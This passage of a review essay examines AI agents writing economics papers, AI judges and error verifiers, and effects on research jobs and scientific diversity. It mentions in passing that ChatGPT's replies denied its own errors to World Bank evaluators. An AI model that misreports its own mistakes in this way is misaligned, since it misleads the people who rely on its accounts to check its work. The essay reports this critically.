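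All these methods treat the human codes as correct. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025), human coders who devised their own codes agreed poorly, with an alpha of 0.2. They did well on difficult sentences but tended to overcomplicate easy ones. The far better agreement in the camp study suggests that shared definitions and training help. But if coders give refugees' words too little credit, which is a testimonial injustice in Fricker's sense, a model trained on their labels will reproduce the error, and a correction based on those labels won't remove it. One way to check for this is to have refugees code some of the interviews too.

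Marston and colleagues recommend that people review everything the model labels as safety, discrimination, income or sanitation, but only spot-check what it labels as food or medical treatment. The woman whom the clinic turned away would be in the medical category. Reviewers with time to check only some of the model's work would have a chance of finding her if they took a random sample from every category.

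## Automated policy papers and the displacement of researchers

The economist David Yanagizawa-Drott and his team at the University of Zurich have automated entire studies, from choosing a question to writing the paper, in Project APE (Autonomous Policy Evaluation). Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) report in *Verifying the Verifiers* that the system wrote 1,000 papers between January and April 2026, each estimating the effect of a policy such as a tax, subsidy or law. They hope such papers will eventually give governments evidence on far more policies than economists have time to study.

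The project is also relevant to the criticism that chatbots displace researchers. Junior economists learn their trade by cleaning data, writing code and running the first estimates, and the system does all three.

### From a question to a ranked paper

The system runs on Claude Code, a program through which Anthropic's models can execute code and edit files. Researchers call software that works through many steps towards a goal an agent. According to *Project APE*, a summary of the team's methodology page, the agent used the model Claude Opus 4.6 and produced a paper in five steps:

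1. The agent proposes policy questions, and other models rank them.
2. It downloads public data, such as surveys and government statistics. If the data aren't available, it is supposed to change the question rather than make data up.
3. It writes and runs the statistical code, then drafts the paper.
4. Other models comment on the theory, the tables and figures and the prose, and write referee reports like those of a journal. The agent then revises the paper.
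5. Automatic checks look for invented data in the code and rerun the analysis. A paper that fails gets extra losses in the ranking.

Eleven models from seven companies do the reviewing and auditing, so that no model evaluates its own work.

The agent can't interview a farmer or run a field trial. It can study only places with published data that a program can download, and many unevaluated policies are probably in places without such data. According to a catalogue entry also titled *Project APE*, the project warns against using its papers to make policy because nobody has peer-reviewed them.

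Each finished paper enters a tournament against other AI papers and against human papers from the *American Economic Review* and the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small Google model, judges two papers at a time without being told who wrote them. It is instructed to favour novel questions, credible methods and openness about limitations. The team chose a judge from a different company than the model that wrote the papers because models tend to rate their own writing more highly.

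### A gap of 480 points

Zampa (2026), in *Following the Crowd*, collected the scores on 13 April 2026. The 41 human papers averaged 1743 Elo points and the 981 AI papers averaged 1263. Elo is a rating system from chess, in which a player gains points by winning and gains more by beating a stronger opponent. Arpelo's *How it works*, from a site that rates athletes, gives the definition of the scale: a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The chance that the higher-rated paper wins is therefore

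P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

For a gap of 480 points, this is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−1.2)), or about 94 percent.

*The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) reports that human papers actually won 82.9 percent of their matches against AI papers. The two figures can both be right, because the chance of beating an opponent with the average rating isn't the same as the average chance of winning across all opponents. Suppose a human paper with 1743 points plays equally often against AI papers with 1663 and 863 points, which average 1263. It should beat the stronger ones 61 percent of the time and the weaker ones 99 percent, or about 80 percent overall. If the tournament matched human papers mainly with the better AI papers, their win rate would be lower still.

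The win rate also depends on which model is the judge. *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) reports that the project was using a different judge, Gemini 3 Flash, in February 2026. A new judge can change the win rate even if the papers stay the same, so comparing win rates from before and after the switch doesn't reliably show progress.

The project's main ranking uses a second system, TrueSkill, which estimates each paper's quality and how uncertain that estimate is. A paper's score is the estimate minus three times the uncertainty. For example, a paper with an estimate of 25 and an uncertainty of 2 scores 19, while one with an estimate of 28 and an uncertainty of 5 scores 13. Human papers had an average score of 27.8 and AI papers 12.3.

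These scores reflect one point in time. In April the tournament was adding about 50 matches a day, and Anthropic has since released stronger models than Opus 4.6. The project has moved on to testing whether AI can find the errors in its papers.

### Crowded and sparse topics

Zampa, an economist at the Geneva Graduate Institute, wanted to know whether agents write better papers on subjects that many economists have already studied. Models often do badly on material unlike their training data, so an agent might write a better paper on minimum wages in the United States than on a subject with few earlier papers to imitate.

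To measure how crowded a subject is, Zampa took 1,674,731 English abstracts of economics papers published since 2000 and added those of the tournament papers. A language model turned each abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that abstracts on similar subjects get similar lists. The similarity of two abstracts, s, is 1 when their lists point in exactly the same direction and about 0 when the subjects are unrelated. For each paper i, Zampa then found the 100 most similar abstracts and calculated

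Sᵢ = (1/100) × Σⱼ exp((sᵢⱼ − 1)/τ)

The sum runs over those 100 neighbours, and τ sets how fast a neighbour's contribution shrinks as its similarity falls. With τ at 0.10, Zampa's main choice, a neighbour with a similarity of 0.9 contributes exp(−1), or 0.37, and one with a similarity of 0.7 contributes exp(−3), or 0.05. A paper surrounded by close neighbours therefore scores much higher than one whose nearest neighbours are only loosely related.

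Zampa then tested whether papers with higher density scores did better in the tournament, allowing for how many matches each had played and what share were against AI papers. The results are for an increase of one standard deviation in density:

| | Change in Elo (95% interval) | Change in TrueSkill score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 928 AI papers | 45.0 (6.9 to 83.1) | 1.20 (0.15 to 2.26) |
| 41 human papers | 10.8 (−34.3 to 56.0) | 0.27 (−0.74 to 1.28) |
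| AI minus human, from a joint model | 71.5 (−35.0 to 178.1) | 3.26 (0.27 to 6.25) |

AI papers on denser subjects had higher ratings at all six values of τ that Zampa tried. The effect is modest. A 45-point lead raises the chance of winning a match from 50 to 56 percent and is less than a tenth of the gap between AI and human papers. Agents that wrote only on dense subjects would still lose most of their matches against human papers.

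The evidence that human papers differ from AI papers is weak. The interval for human papers runs from −34 to 56 points, which includes the AI papers' 45-point gain. The difference between the two groups is uncertain on the Elo scale and statistically significant on the TrueSkill scale, but the TrueSkill result is fragile. It comes from a joint model, which estimates a difference of 3.26 and assumes that the number of matches and the mix of opponents affect AI and human papers equally. Subtracting the separate estimates gives a difference of 0.93, which is well within the margin of error.

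*The Economist* was less careful. In a passage that Cowen (2026) quotes in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, it reported that people performed at the same level regardless of the size of the literature. Forty-one papers can't establish that, especially since two leading journals had accepted them all. An editor may accept a paper on an obscure subject only if it is unusually good, which would hide any disadvantage of working on such a subject.

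Zampa prefers the explanation that agents have more patterns to draw on in crowded areas. The judge, also an LLM, may instead favor familiar subjects. Zampa replies that such a bias should have helped the human papers too, but this reply depends on the result for human papers, which is weak. Crowded subjects may also have better public data, and the analysis doesn't control for data quality or the country studied.

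The explanation matters for development research. If agents lack good data on Malawi, better statistics would help them. If they depend on earlier papers, Malawi would remain a harder subject even with excellent data. If the judge just favors familiar topics, the agents' papers on Malawi may be better than their rank indicates.

### Ideas and execution

Li, at Tsinghua University in Beijing, split the quality gap between AI-written and human-written papers into ideas and execution. The study covers 912 AI papers and 41 human papers from the same project.

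To grade the ideas, a model first condensed each paper's abstract and introduction into a paragraph of 120 to 150 words, leaving out the results. Two other models, which Li's team had trained on past publication decisions, then estimated the probability that the idea was "exceptional", meaning worthy of a top economics journal. The average probability was 47.1 percent for human papers and 16.5 percent for AI papers.

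Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored the execution of the full papers from 1 to 5 on six criteria. Human papers averaged 4.38 and AI papers 3.84. The AI papers came closest to the human papers on robustness checks, which test whether a result holds under other reasonable analyses. They were furthest behind in explaining why a policy had an effect.

Li expressed both gaps as Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread within the groups. The gap in ideas was 2.23 and the gap in execution 0.90. The study's best-known figure follows from these two:

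2.23 ÷ (2.23 + 0.90) = 71 percent for ideas, leaving 29 percent for execution

Li calls this a variance decomposition, but it is only the ratio of two effect sizes. It doesn't mean that better ideas would close 71 percent of the gap in the tournament. A paper's tournament rank correlated more strongly with its execution score (0.40) than with its idea score (0.22).

The idea score also gives the human papers an advantage. Li's team trained the graders to recognise what prestigious journals publish, and all the human papers came from prestigious journals. Their introductions had presumably improved through seminars and several rounds of refereeing, so the graders may have rewarded a well-presented idea. The graders had learned mostly from management research, not economics. Averaging the two graders' scores produced a larger effect size than either grader gave alone, which raises the share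 that Li attributes to ideas.

Only 7 of the 912 AI papers beat the median human paper on both measures. About a quarter of the human papers would do so if the two measures were unrelated, since half beat the median on each. But 585 AI papers, or 64 percent, scored above the lowest human score in the sample on each measure.

A simpler count supports the idea that the agents had a narrow repertoire. About 74 percent of the AI papers relied on difference-in-differences, compared with 24 percent of the human ones. This method compares how an outcome changed in places that adopted a policy with how it changed in places that didn't. It works only if the outcome would have followed the same trend in both groups without the policy, which takes judgement to establish. *AI One-Shot Papers* reports that the economist Paul Goldsmith-Pinkham found a similar contrast with a much larger group of human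 papers, the working papers of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER). This American organisation's series carries much of the new research by leading economists. Nearly 74 percent of the project's papers mentioned the method at least three times, against about 35 percent of the NBER papers.

The project's design explains part of this. Its agents look for policy changes in public data, and difference-in-differences suits those well. Only 0.2 percent of the AI papers used randomised trials, compared with 10 percent of the human ones, because the agents don't collect data and so can't run trials. Development economists often use such trials, so this gap probably matters more in their field than in most.

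### Agents and economists on the same tasks

Serafin Grundl got the opposite ranking after comparing three AI agents with human researchers who had worked on the same problems of cause and effect, as Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* reports. Typical estimates were similar, but the human estimates included more extreme values.

Three AI reviewers then ranked the code and write-ups in 300 groups, each containing one human submission and one from each agent. On average, each reviewer ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 first, its GPT-5.3-Codex second, Claude Opus 4.6 third and the human researchers last.

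Two of the reviewers, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, were also contestants. But a preference for their own work doesn't explain the result, because Opus ranked itself third and Google's Gemini, which had no submission, gave the same ranking. The reviewers may still all favor the tidy structure that models give to code and prose. Extreme estimates also don't prove that the people were wrong, because an unusual estimate can come from a mistake or from noticing a problem that everyone else missed.

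Opus 4.6 beat people in Grundl's comparison but lost to them in Zurich. Three differences can explain this. First, Grundl's researchers and agents worked on the same assigned tasks, while the Zurich agents had to find a question worth asking, which is where Li found them weakest. Second, Grundl's human submissions were assigned analyses, while the Zurich system was compared with finished articles that two leading journals had accepted. Third, a journal article has to explain why its result matters and how the policy worked, while an assigned task mostly requires a sound estimate.

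An economist can resemble either group at different times. If a ministry already knows its question, such as whether a fertiliser subsidy raised maize yields, an agent may produce a good estimate. The agent would be less useful for discovering that the subsidy went mostly to richer farmers if nobody had thought to ask about that.

### What an AI judge can miss

The tournament ranking, Zampa's outcomes and Li's execution scores all come from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. If that model makes a systematic error, it could affect all three results, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

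Hiding the authors' names solves only part of the problem. A model may have been trained on the human papers or earlier drafts of them, and could rate them higher for that reason, which would exaggerate the human lead. IZA, a labour economics institute in Bonn, summarises research in which AI reviewers favoured male authors, famous economists and prestigious institutions even when the content was identical. The reviewers also had difficulty telling top papers from good AI-generated ones, which would make the human lead look smaller than it is.

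Results in other studies also depend heavily on the choice of judge. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) finds that a second AI judge passed twice as many papers by nine research agents as the official judge did, although both ranked the agents' developers in the same order. A judge's ranking may therefore be more reliable than its decision on whether a paper is good enough. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes that an automated reviewer from Stanford "cannot be trusted in isolation".

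A paper can rank highly and read well but still be wrong. In *Beyond fabrication*, most of the unsupported numbers were real results that the agent had attached to the wrong experiment or measure. Someone who checked only that each number appeared in the agent's files would have accepted almost all of them.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott have therefore listed types of error and tested how well different models find them. The first reasoning models found around 30 percent of the errors. By February 2026, about eighteen months later, the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99 percent in papers with a single error each. Models find a smaller share when a paper contains several errors, and their stated confidence is still a poor guide to when a person should check.

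The two economists then had an AI verifier check all 1,000 Zurich papers. According to *The Economist*, none was free of errors and 842 had at least one severe error. Some of these errors invalidated the paper's main result. For comparison, the magazine asked Refine, a firm that checks research, to examine 100 papers that the top five economics journals had accepted in 2026. Refine's software raised 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper. A human reviewer then looked over the serious ones, and only one paper in ten turned out to contain a grave error.

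The 84 and 10 percent figures come from checks that used different tools and definitions, and the magazine says they aren't directly comparable. Software also flags most human papers if the threshold is low. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran an LLM on the data and code behind 4,452 published articles and flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of them, or 78 percent, counting those in appendices. A fair comparison would mix AI and human papers, run one verifier on all of them and have economists check a random sample of its findings without knowing which papers were by AI.

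Such a comparison would still underestimate what is missing from a paper. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Refine caught the most errors that all the other systems missed. Litvak didn't count false alarms, so a system that flagged everything could also have scored well.

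### Selective substitution

Zampa thinks the pattern in the Zurich papers could lead to what the paper calls "selective substitution", in which machines take over research that extends established lines of work and institutions respond by hiring fewer junior researchers. Fewer people would then acquire the skill and independence that original work requires. Research output may rise for some years before the supply of new ideas falls. Zampa presents this as a possibility that the results don't establish.

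There is good evidence that machines can do routine research. Schwartz and colleagues' workflow checked published results, made a calculation at least ten times faster without losing accuracy in 496 articles, and added an analysis that fitted the original aims in 923 articles. Research assistants often do this kind of work. Schwartz was a contractor for Anthropic on the project, but the counts come from published articles and others can run the workflow.

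In August 2026, Jason Furman, the top White House economist under President Obama, built a system that turns a topic, often a single line, into a full paper. Furman (2026), in *AI-Generated Economics Papers*, presents five examples, including a 65-page study of whether data centres raise local electricity prices. Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, reports that Furman told Axios AI with fact-checking agents is now more reliable than any person. On his own page, Furman warns that nobody has verified the papers and that they may contain mistakes.

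The other half of the claim, that machines will remain weak at original work, is less certain. Furman still finds them less creative than the best people, and Li's results agree. But both Zurich studies concern models from early 2026, and AI has since proved famous open conjectures in mathematics. That doesn't guarantee similar success in economics, because a computer can check a mathematical proof but not a new explanation of poverty. Still, it would be risky to plan economists' careers on the assumption that machines will never produce good ideas.

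### Whether junior posts are shrinking

Even if machines do assistants' work, institutions may not hire fewer assistants. If analysis becomes cheaper, economists may start more projects and need as many people as before to check the results.

*Is AI Replacing Human Research Assistants?* (Wallsten, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on hiring. Economists usually thank their research assistants in a paper's acknowledgments, so Wallsten used language models to read the acknowledgments of all 11,718 NBER working papers from January 2018 to October 2026. The share of papers in which economists thanked an assistant fell from 40 percent before ChatGPT's release to 37 percent afterwards.

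That is a relative fall of about one in thirteen, and some of it may be a return to normal. The share was highest in 2021 and 2022, possibly because economists employed more assistants during the pandemic. Compared with 2018 and 2019 alone, the fall is only two to two and a half percentage points and borderline significant. Among authors who published in both periods, the share who thanked assistants fell by three to five points. This is firmer evidence that practice changed, because it doesn't depend on a changing mix of authors.

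The fall doesn't match reported AI use across fields. Asset pricing, a branch of finance, had one of the largest drops, 10 points, yet none of its 2026 papers disclosed AI use. About one in twenty NBER papers now does. Economists may be using AI without saying so, or the drop may have another cause, such as tighter budgets.

One small group of papers is consistent with AI replacing research assistants. In the NBER's series on statistical methods, between 29 and 52 percent of papers thanked an assistant each year from 2018 to 2025. In 2026 only 2 of 28 did, and 8 of the 28 disclosed AI use, mostly for drafting and coding. The same authors still thanked assistants in 39 percent of their other papers that year, which suggests that they were still hiring assistants but needed them less for methods papers. Wallsten found this pattern after checking every field, so it may be partly due to chance.

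Acknowledgments are an imperfect record of jobs. An economist may thank an assistant who worked ten hours in the same words as one who worked for a year, so hours could fall sharply without changing the acknowledgments. Any effect would also appear late, because agents that could carry out a long analysis with little supervision arrived only in 2025, and many of the papers from 2026 began earlier. Wallsten also expects economists to take years to reorganise their work around the new tools. The data are therefore evidence against a sudden collapse in hiring, but they provide little evidence either way about a slow decline.

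Claude carried out Wallsten's own study under his direction, from collecting the pages to drafting the text, and ChatGPT ran an independent replication. Reading thousands of acknowledgments is a typical task for a research assistant. Whether Claude and ChatGPT displaced anyone depends on what Wallsten would have done without them. He might have hired a student, or dropped the idea because reading 11,718 pages would have cost too much. The same question applies to the Zurich papers, since most of the policies they evaluate might otherwise have gone unstudied.

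Furman's answer to a hypothetical question suggests larger changes ahead. He told Axios that if he ran the White House Council of Economic Advisers today and had to choose between 20 staff members with current or future doctorates and the available AI systems, he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly" choose the AI. People would still have to attend meetings and talk to Congress and the press, but he said that was a small part of the work. This is one former official's view, and he makes no hiring decisions there now, but views like his influence the people who do.

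Job data for development research are missing. The NBER series mostly reflects economists at well-funded American universities. It doesn't cover the consultants who evaluate aid projects, the research staff of charities and ministries, or the local assistants who interview households, translate the answers and clean the data. The World Bank's finding that AI has reduced demand for entry-level workers in American software and service firms is a reason to look for similar losses in consultancy, but it doesn't show that they have occurred.

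Such losses would be hard to measure now because consultants also lost contracts when the United States closed its aid agency, USAID, in 2025. A useful study would track job advertisements and consultancy contracts by seniority, country and task, and compare desk work with fieldwork. If AI were the cause, openings for summarising documents should fall faster than openings for conducting interviews, whereas budget cuts would be more likely to reduce both.

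That comparison would also show who is harmed. Agents can analyse a published survey but can't interview people in person, so interviewers may keep their work. Local researchers who would once have moved up from interviewing to analysis could find the analysis jobs gone. Poorer countries would then still supply the data, but fewer of their researchers would interpret it.

### Skills and control over research

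Fewer junior posts would mean fewer skilled researchers only if those posts teach something that people can't learn elsewhere. The editors of the *European Journal of Development Research* assume this when they discourage beginners from using AI to draft text or analyse data. Someone cleaning survey data can learn, for example, that interviewers probably never reached a village recorded as having no poor households. But an assistant may also spend months reformatting spreadsheets and learn little. AI could free that assistant to work on a question of their own, which would increase originality, whereas Zampa fears a decrease.

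Trainee economists are adults who have chosen their subject, and many will work with AI for their whole careers, so the fall in Chinese pupils' exam marks after they started using AI is a poor guide to how it will affect them. They need to retain the ability to tell when an analysis is wrong. *The Economist* reports an experiment by Alexis Akira Toda of Emory University in which AI made it easier to check a suspected flaw in economic theory papers but didn't reliably replace the human judgement that located the flaw. If juniors acquire that judgement by making and correcting their own mistakes, losing the practice could leave them less able to find such flaws.

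The management scholars Dirk Lindebaum and Peter Fleming object to the tools even when nobody loses a job. In *ChatGPT Undermines Human Reflexivity, Scientific Responsibility and Responsible Management Research* (2024), they argue that researchers who hand over the thinking also stop examining the assumptions behind it, and so can't take proper responsibility for the result. These researchers lose epistemic agency, meaning control over how they form and justify their beliefs. For example, an economist who approves an agent's paper without knowing why it compared those particular districts has given up some of that control, even if the estimate is right.

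Professors were delegating analysis to assistants long before ChatGPT, and some never looked at the code, so the objection applies to careless delegation of any kind. Delegating to an AI agent is different because a human assistant learns from the work and can explain and answer for it later. An agent can generate an explanation on request, but that explanation may be false, as the World Bank's evaluators found when ChatGPT's replies denied its errors.

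Researchers could test part of Lindebaum and Fleming's philosophical argument by asking authors to defend the main choices in their own papers without a computer, then comparing those who had used AI heavily with those who hadn't. Authors who choose to rely on AI may have understood their methods less well to begin with, so it would be better to assign the tools at random.

One trial will give some researchers access to AI and follow their careers for 24 months. Its entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for experiments, lists outcomes such as how often journals reject the researchers' papers without review or invite a revision, and how many working papers the researchers circulate. None of the listed outcomes measures what the researchers can still do without AI. The trial will also examine whether the benefit depends on a researcher's experience, which is close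 to the question of whether beginners lose out. The start date is now May 2026, so full results can't arrive before the middle of 2028.

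## Effects on the volume and variety of published science

A researcher who publishes more papers thanks to AI benefits, but the field may not if everyone's extra papers address the same questions. Messeri and Crockett (2024) warn in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* that science may "produce more but understand less". Testing this claim that chatbots distort what a field knows requires evidence from across many papers.

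### Monocultures and illusions of understanding

Lisa Messeri, an anthropologist, and Molly Crockett, a psychologist, expect AI to make science more efficient but more fragile by encouraging two kinds of monoculture. In farming, planting a single crop is efficient, but one pest can destroy the whole harvest.

A monoculture of knowing arises when scientists favour one way of asking and answering questions. For example, when social scientists moved their studies online, before chatbots, they relied more on what people reported about themselves and less on observed behaviour, because a questionnaire is easy to put on a web page. In development research, AI could favour questions that a program can answer from published surveys over questions that take a year of fieldwork in a village.

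A monoculture of knowers arises when research reflects a single social position and its assumptions. For a long time most scientists came from similar backgrounds and mistook their shared outlook for neutrality. If a ministry stopped asking an economist, a herder and an aid worker about drought and asked one chatbot instead, it would lose their different assumptions.

Scientists may not notice either monoculture, because they can also suffer from illusions of understanding:

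- Illusion of explanatory depth: people think they can explain something better than they can. An economist whose model predicts accurately which households are poor may believe that it also reveals why they are poor.
- Illusion of exploratory breadth: scientists mistake the hypotheses that AI tools can test for all the hypotheses anyone could test.
- Illusion of objectivity: scientists believe that an AI tool has no standpoint, or that it can represent every standpoint. A team that simulates refugees with a chatbot might think it has heard from all of them.

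Psychologists have good evidence for part of this. In several experiments, people who searched the internet for explanations overestimated their own knowledge. Messeri and Crockett rely on argument to extend this finding to whole disciplines, and they present it as a risk.

They also argue that better models won't remove the risk. That is plausible for explanatory depth, since people are more likely to mistake a prediction for an explanation when it is more accurate. But AI can now help with a wider range of questions. Crockett said in Scientific American's *Too Much Trust in AI Poses Unexpected Threats to the Scientific Process* that qualitative research is "not addressable with AI tools", but models have since coded invented accounts of camp life almost as consistently as people do. A monoculture of purely quantitative research therefore looks less likely than it did in 2024.

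### Narrower topics in the natural sciences

The best-known evidence that science is narrowing comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* has since published. The team searched 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. A language model trained to recognise AI use from titles and abstracts identified 310,957 papers, or 0.75 percent, as using AI.

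We can learn little about chatbots from most of these papers. The most common tools were older methods of finding patterns in data, such as support vector machines, which sort cases into categories, and neural networks that process images. LLMs are also among the frequently used tools, but Hao and colleagues call their analysis of the years since ChatGPT preliminary. Their method also misses a paper that a chemist drafts with ChatGPT without saying so.

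Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 for the others. But AI papers had fewer junior authors, with an average of 1.99 compared with 2.89 on other papers. The gap was much smaller for established scientists, at 3.58 and 4.01. This fits the fear that AI displaces beginners, although projects that analyse existing data may always have needed fewer people than those that run experiments.

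The team measured variety with embeddings, the lists of numbers that Zampa used to compare economics abstracts. It compared how widely the embeddings spread in samples of AI papers and of other papers. The spread was 4.63 percent smaller for AI papers. It was also smaller for AI papers in all six disciplines and in more than 70 percent of their subfields.

Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues describe "lonely crowds" that gather around a popular problem without building on each other's work. Scientists seem to have used AI mostly where data were plentiful. A topic's funding or influence made almost no difference.

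The abstract's claim that AI adoption "shrinks the collective volume of scientific topics studied" goes beyond what the team measured, because the team compared AI papers with other papers rather than the same fields with and without AI. A field can gain a narrow cluster of AI papers without losing any topics, and it shrinks only if scientists abandon other subjects to join the cluster. Papers that share any tool, such as electron microscopes, may also cover a narrower range of topics, so a comparison with another popular tool would help to show whether the narrowing is specific to AI.

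Embedding similarity can also mislead because it rises with text length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined Liu's earlier finding that conservatives' comments on Reddit had become more alike after ChatGPT appeared, while liberals' comments changed much less. When they cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths, average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150, a rise eight times as large as the original finding. Changes in comment length reproduced 81 percent of the difference between the two groups. On Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, length reproduced all of an apparent loss of variety.

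Liu's original finding came from a language model that had not been trained to compare texts. Hao and colleagues used a model trained on scientific papers and their citations, but models built to compare texts can also be sensitive to length. Liu and Shu tried two such models, and one was barely sensitive to length while the other was more sensitive than the original model. Repeating Hao and colleagues' comparison with AI and non-AI abstracts of equal length would settle whether length affected their result.

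By contrast, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers that used AI were more novel on average and attracted more citations, though the benefit depended heavily on how the scientists used it. This result and the previous one can both be true, because each AI paper may be unusual for its own field while AI papers as a group resemble one another.

Neither result transfers easily to development research. Hao and colleagues left out economics, sociology and political science, and much of what they found depends on where data exist. The most relevant part may be their proposed remedy, which the University of Chicago's *New research shows how AI tools are expanding individual capabilities* describes as AI systems that help scientists gather new kinds of data from places they couldn't reach before. Such systems would help in the countries whose policies the Zurich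 agents couldn't study for lack of data.

### More papers and a weaker sign of quality

The strongest evidence on how chatbots affect writing comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They studied 2.1 million preprints posted from January 2018 to June 2024. Preprints are papers that authors put online without waiting for peer review. These came from arXiv, which covers physics, mathematics, computing and some economics; bioRxiv, which covers biology; and SSRN, a server for working papers.

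The team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, learned how the rewriting changed word frequencies, and looked for the same changes in later abstracts. It treated an author's first suspicious abstract as the point when that author began using an LLM. It then compared the author's output before and after that point with the output of similar authors who showed no sign of using an LLM.

Adopters' output rose by 36.2 percent on arXiv, 52.9 percent on bioRxiv and 59.8 percent on SSRN, relative to the other authors. The gains were larger for authors who probably weren't native English speakers. On SSRN, output rose by 88.9 percent for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and by 46.2 percent for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Similarly, *Large language models reshape the language of science* (2025) reports that non-native authors whose vocabulary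 became more complex increased their yearly output relative to native speakers.

This supports Okello's argument that chatbots can remove a language barrier. Names are a crude guide to first language, though, and comparing Asian and Caucasian names provides little evidence about scholars in Africa. The size of the gains is also uncertain. An author who writes six papers in a year has more chances to produce an abstract that looks LLM-written than an author who writes one, so a productive spell may be mistaken for an effect of adopting an LLM. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this and don't claim to have shown causation.

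The extra papers are harder to judge by their prose. The team measured complexity by sentence and word length. Papers with more complex prose were more likely to appear in a journal or at a conference if they showed no signs of LLM use, but less likely if they did. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

Editors who associate sophisticated writing with careful work will therefore make more mistakes. Kusumegi and colleagues fear that editors will rely on the author's university instead. A scholar at a little-known university in Dhaka could then start writing in fluent English without benefiting from it, because it would no longer impress editors.

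The citation evidence counts against the idea of a monoculture. After adopting LLMs, authors cited books 11.9 percent more often, and their references were about four and a half months younger and had slightly fewer citations. The team also examined visits to arXiv after Microsoft added a GPT-4 chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Compared with people arriving from Google, Bing users began to open newer and less-cited papers.

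Models favoured famous papers in the tests where they chose references by themselves. The result here probably differs because people made the final choice, often from search results rather than a model's memory. But a less-cited paper isn't necessarily from a neglected place, and the study didn't track the countries of the cited authors. Its data also predate agents that search and write with little supervision.

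### arXiv's limit on submissions

Submissions have grown much faster since then. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators, which bears out the Berlin panel's worry about overburdened quality checks.

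Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has allowed each person to submit at most two papers a month. Boboris explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and that AI has put that limit in doubt. arXiv calls the rule a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

Submissions reached a record of about 42,000 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The number might have been higher without the limit, so the record doesn't show that the limit failed. October is also a day longer than September, and papers per day rose by only about 1 percent. How much the limit can achieve depends on how much of the growth came from people submitting three or more papers a month.

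Teams can also avoid the limit easily. It applies to the person who submits a paper, not to every author, so large collaborations can have different members submit, which a scholar working alone can't do, as the blogger telescoper (2026) points out. Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of the limit, arguing that arXiv has tied the pace of science to the time its volunteers can spare. Someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory can now get from a question to a result in days, and even rejected papers count towards the limit. But if moderators can't keep up, readers have to sort the papers themselves, which takes them just as long.

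None of these counts measures whether the papers are more alike. Forty thousand papers could cover more topics than twenty thousand, or just the same ones.

### Counting the claims in chatbot answers

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured variety in what chatbots write. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, using 200 different prompts for each. Some topics were general, such as democracy and nuclear weapons, and others were people and historical events from 12 countries. A model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and software grouped the claims that meant the same thing.

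The team summarised the groups with a measure that ecologists use for the variety of species, called Hill-Shannon diversity:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that belong to group i. Suppose two chatbots answer the same question many times about why a region is poor, and both mention the same four causes:

| | Schools | Land ownership | Drought | Export prices | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
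| Chatbot A | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 4.0 |
| Chatbot B | 85% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 1.8 |

A simple count would give both chatbots a score of four. This measure instead gives chatbot B a lower score than a chatbot that mentions two causes equally often, which is closer to the variety chatbot B's users would experience.

Variety increased between late 2022 and 2025 in every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen, which is evidence against a steady narrowing. But the first 40 pages of Google results had an average variety score of 3,110 per topic, 19 percent more than the best model, GPT-5, which averaged 2,621. Models did better when the team gave them search results to work from, which raised their scores by about 657 from a starting point of about 940.

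Hardly anyone reads 40 web pages on a topic or asks a chatbot about it in 200 ways, so the comparison is about what a whole population could encounter. It doesn't show that one person would learn more in an evening by searching the web than by using a chatbot.

The measure also counts false claims the same as true ones. Small models scored higher than large ones. Wright and colleagues attribute this to large models memorising more and so repeating the same things. Small models may also make more mistakes, and each new mistake would raise their score. Checking a sample of the claims for accuracy would help separate these explanations.

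Without search results, the variety of answers differed little between countries, though Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil scored somewhat higher than the rest. Adding search results increased variety most for general topics and for the United States, India, Russia, France and China. The team searched from the United States, so the benefit depended on what those searches could find, as with the skewed sources in earlier audits.

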